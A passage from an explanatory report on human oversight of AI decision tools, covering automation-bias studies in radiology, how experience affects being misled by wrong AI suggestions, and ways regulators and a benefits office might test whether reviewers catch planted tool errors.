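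Practice can have mixed effects. In Benk and Miller's experiment, every group became better at telling cases apart between the rounds with feedback and the rounds without it. People who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their threshold. An office that tested only accuracy after a training course would miss this shift in threshold.

Experience with the task offers some protection against being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a pretend AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers responded when an AI wrongly marked an aneurysm on a brain scan.

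| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: AI right / AI wrong | Scans rated unremarkable: no AI / false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% / 20% | 63% / 23% |
| Moderate | 81% / 25% | 60% / 47% |
| High | 82% / 46% | 63% / 63% |

The most experienced readers ignored the false aneurysm marks, though that study had only 30 ratings in each cell. On mammograms, wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced readers. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the pretend AI in the mammogram study made ten correct suggestions first, to establish its credibility, and 12 of its next 40 were wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback on X-rays lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, twice the drop for all participants together.

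Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to a shifted threshold as novices, but their study is weak evidence for this. Its participants were members of the public, and "expertise" meant knowledge relevant to word puzzles. This knowledge was unrelated to how cautious people were, but that doesn't show whether it protected them against the effect of a recommendation.

Experience is also not the same as knowing how to read a particular tool's output. A radiologist with 20 years' practice may recognise a false mark at once and still not know how often the tool misses a cancer. Training could provide that figure and examples of the cancers the tool tends to miss.

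### Testing reviewers

Regulators will have to decide what counts as proof that reviewers can do their job. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to test compliance with the oversight rules in the EU's AI Act. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the reviewer "has received adequate training". Or researchers could watch reviewers at work and measure whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly.

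A checklist takes few resources, but Douglas County would probably have met its training requirement. Testing reviewers' performance is more convincing but takes far more resources. It requires people who know how to run such studies, the results from one workplace may not apply to another, and it is unclear how often to repeat the tests, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using performance tests where a checklist doesn't give a clear answer.

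The benefits office could run a modest version with closed claims whose outcome it knows. Officers would record a decision on each file, see the tool's output, then decide again and give a reason. The office would deliberately make some of the outputs wrong. A few comprehension questions at the end would help separate officers who misread the flag from those who understood it and still followed it too readily. If the office first gave the course to a randomly chosen half of the officers, it would also learn whether the course works.

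Unless such a test is long, it gives only a rough estimate of any one officer's success rate. An officer who catches five of ten planted errors could have a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. With 100 planted errors spread over 20 officers, the office could estimate the group's average to within about ten percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if the officers differ a lot. That is accurate enough to show whether the group catches most of the tool's mistakes, but not to decide which officers should do the job.
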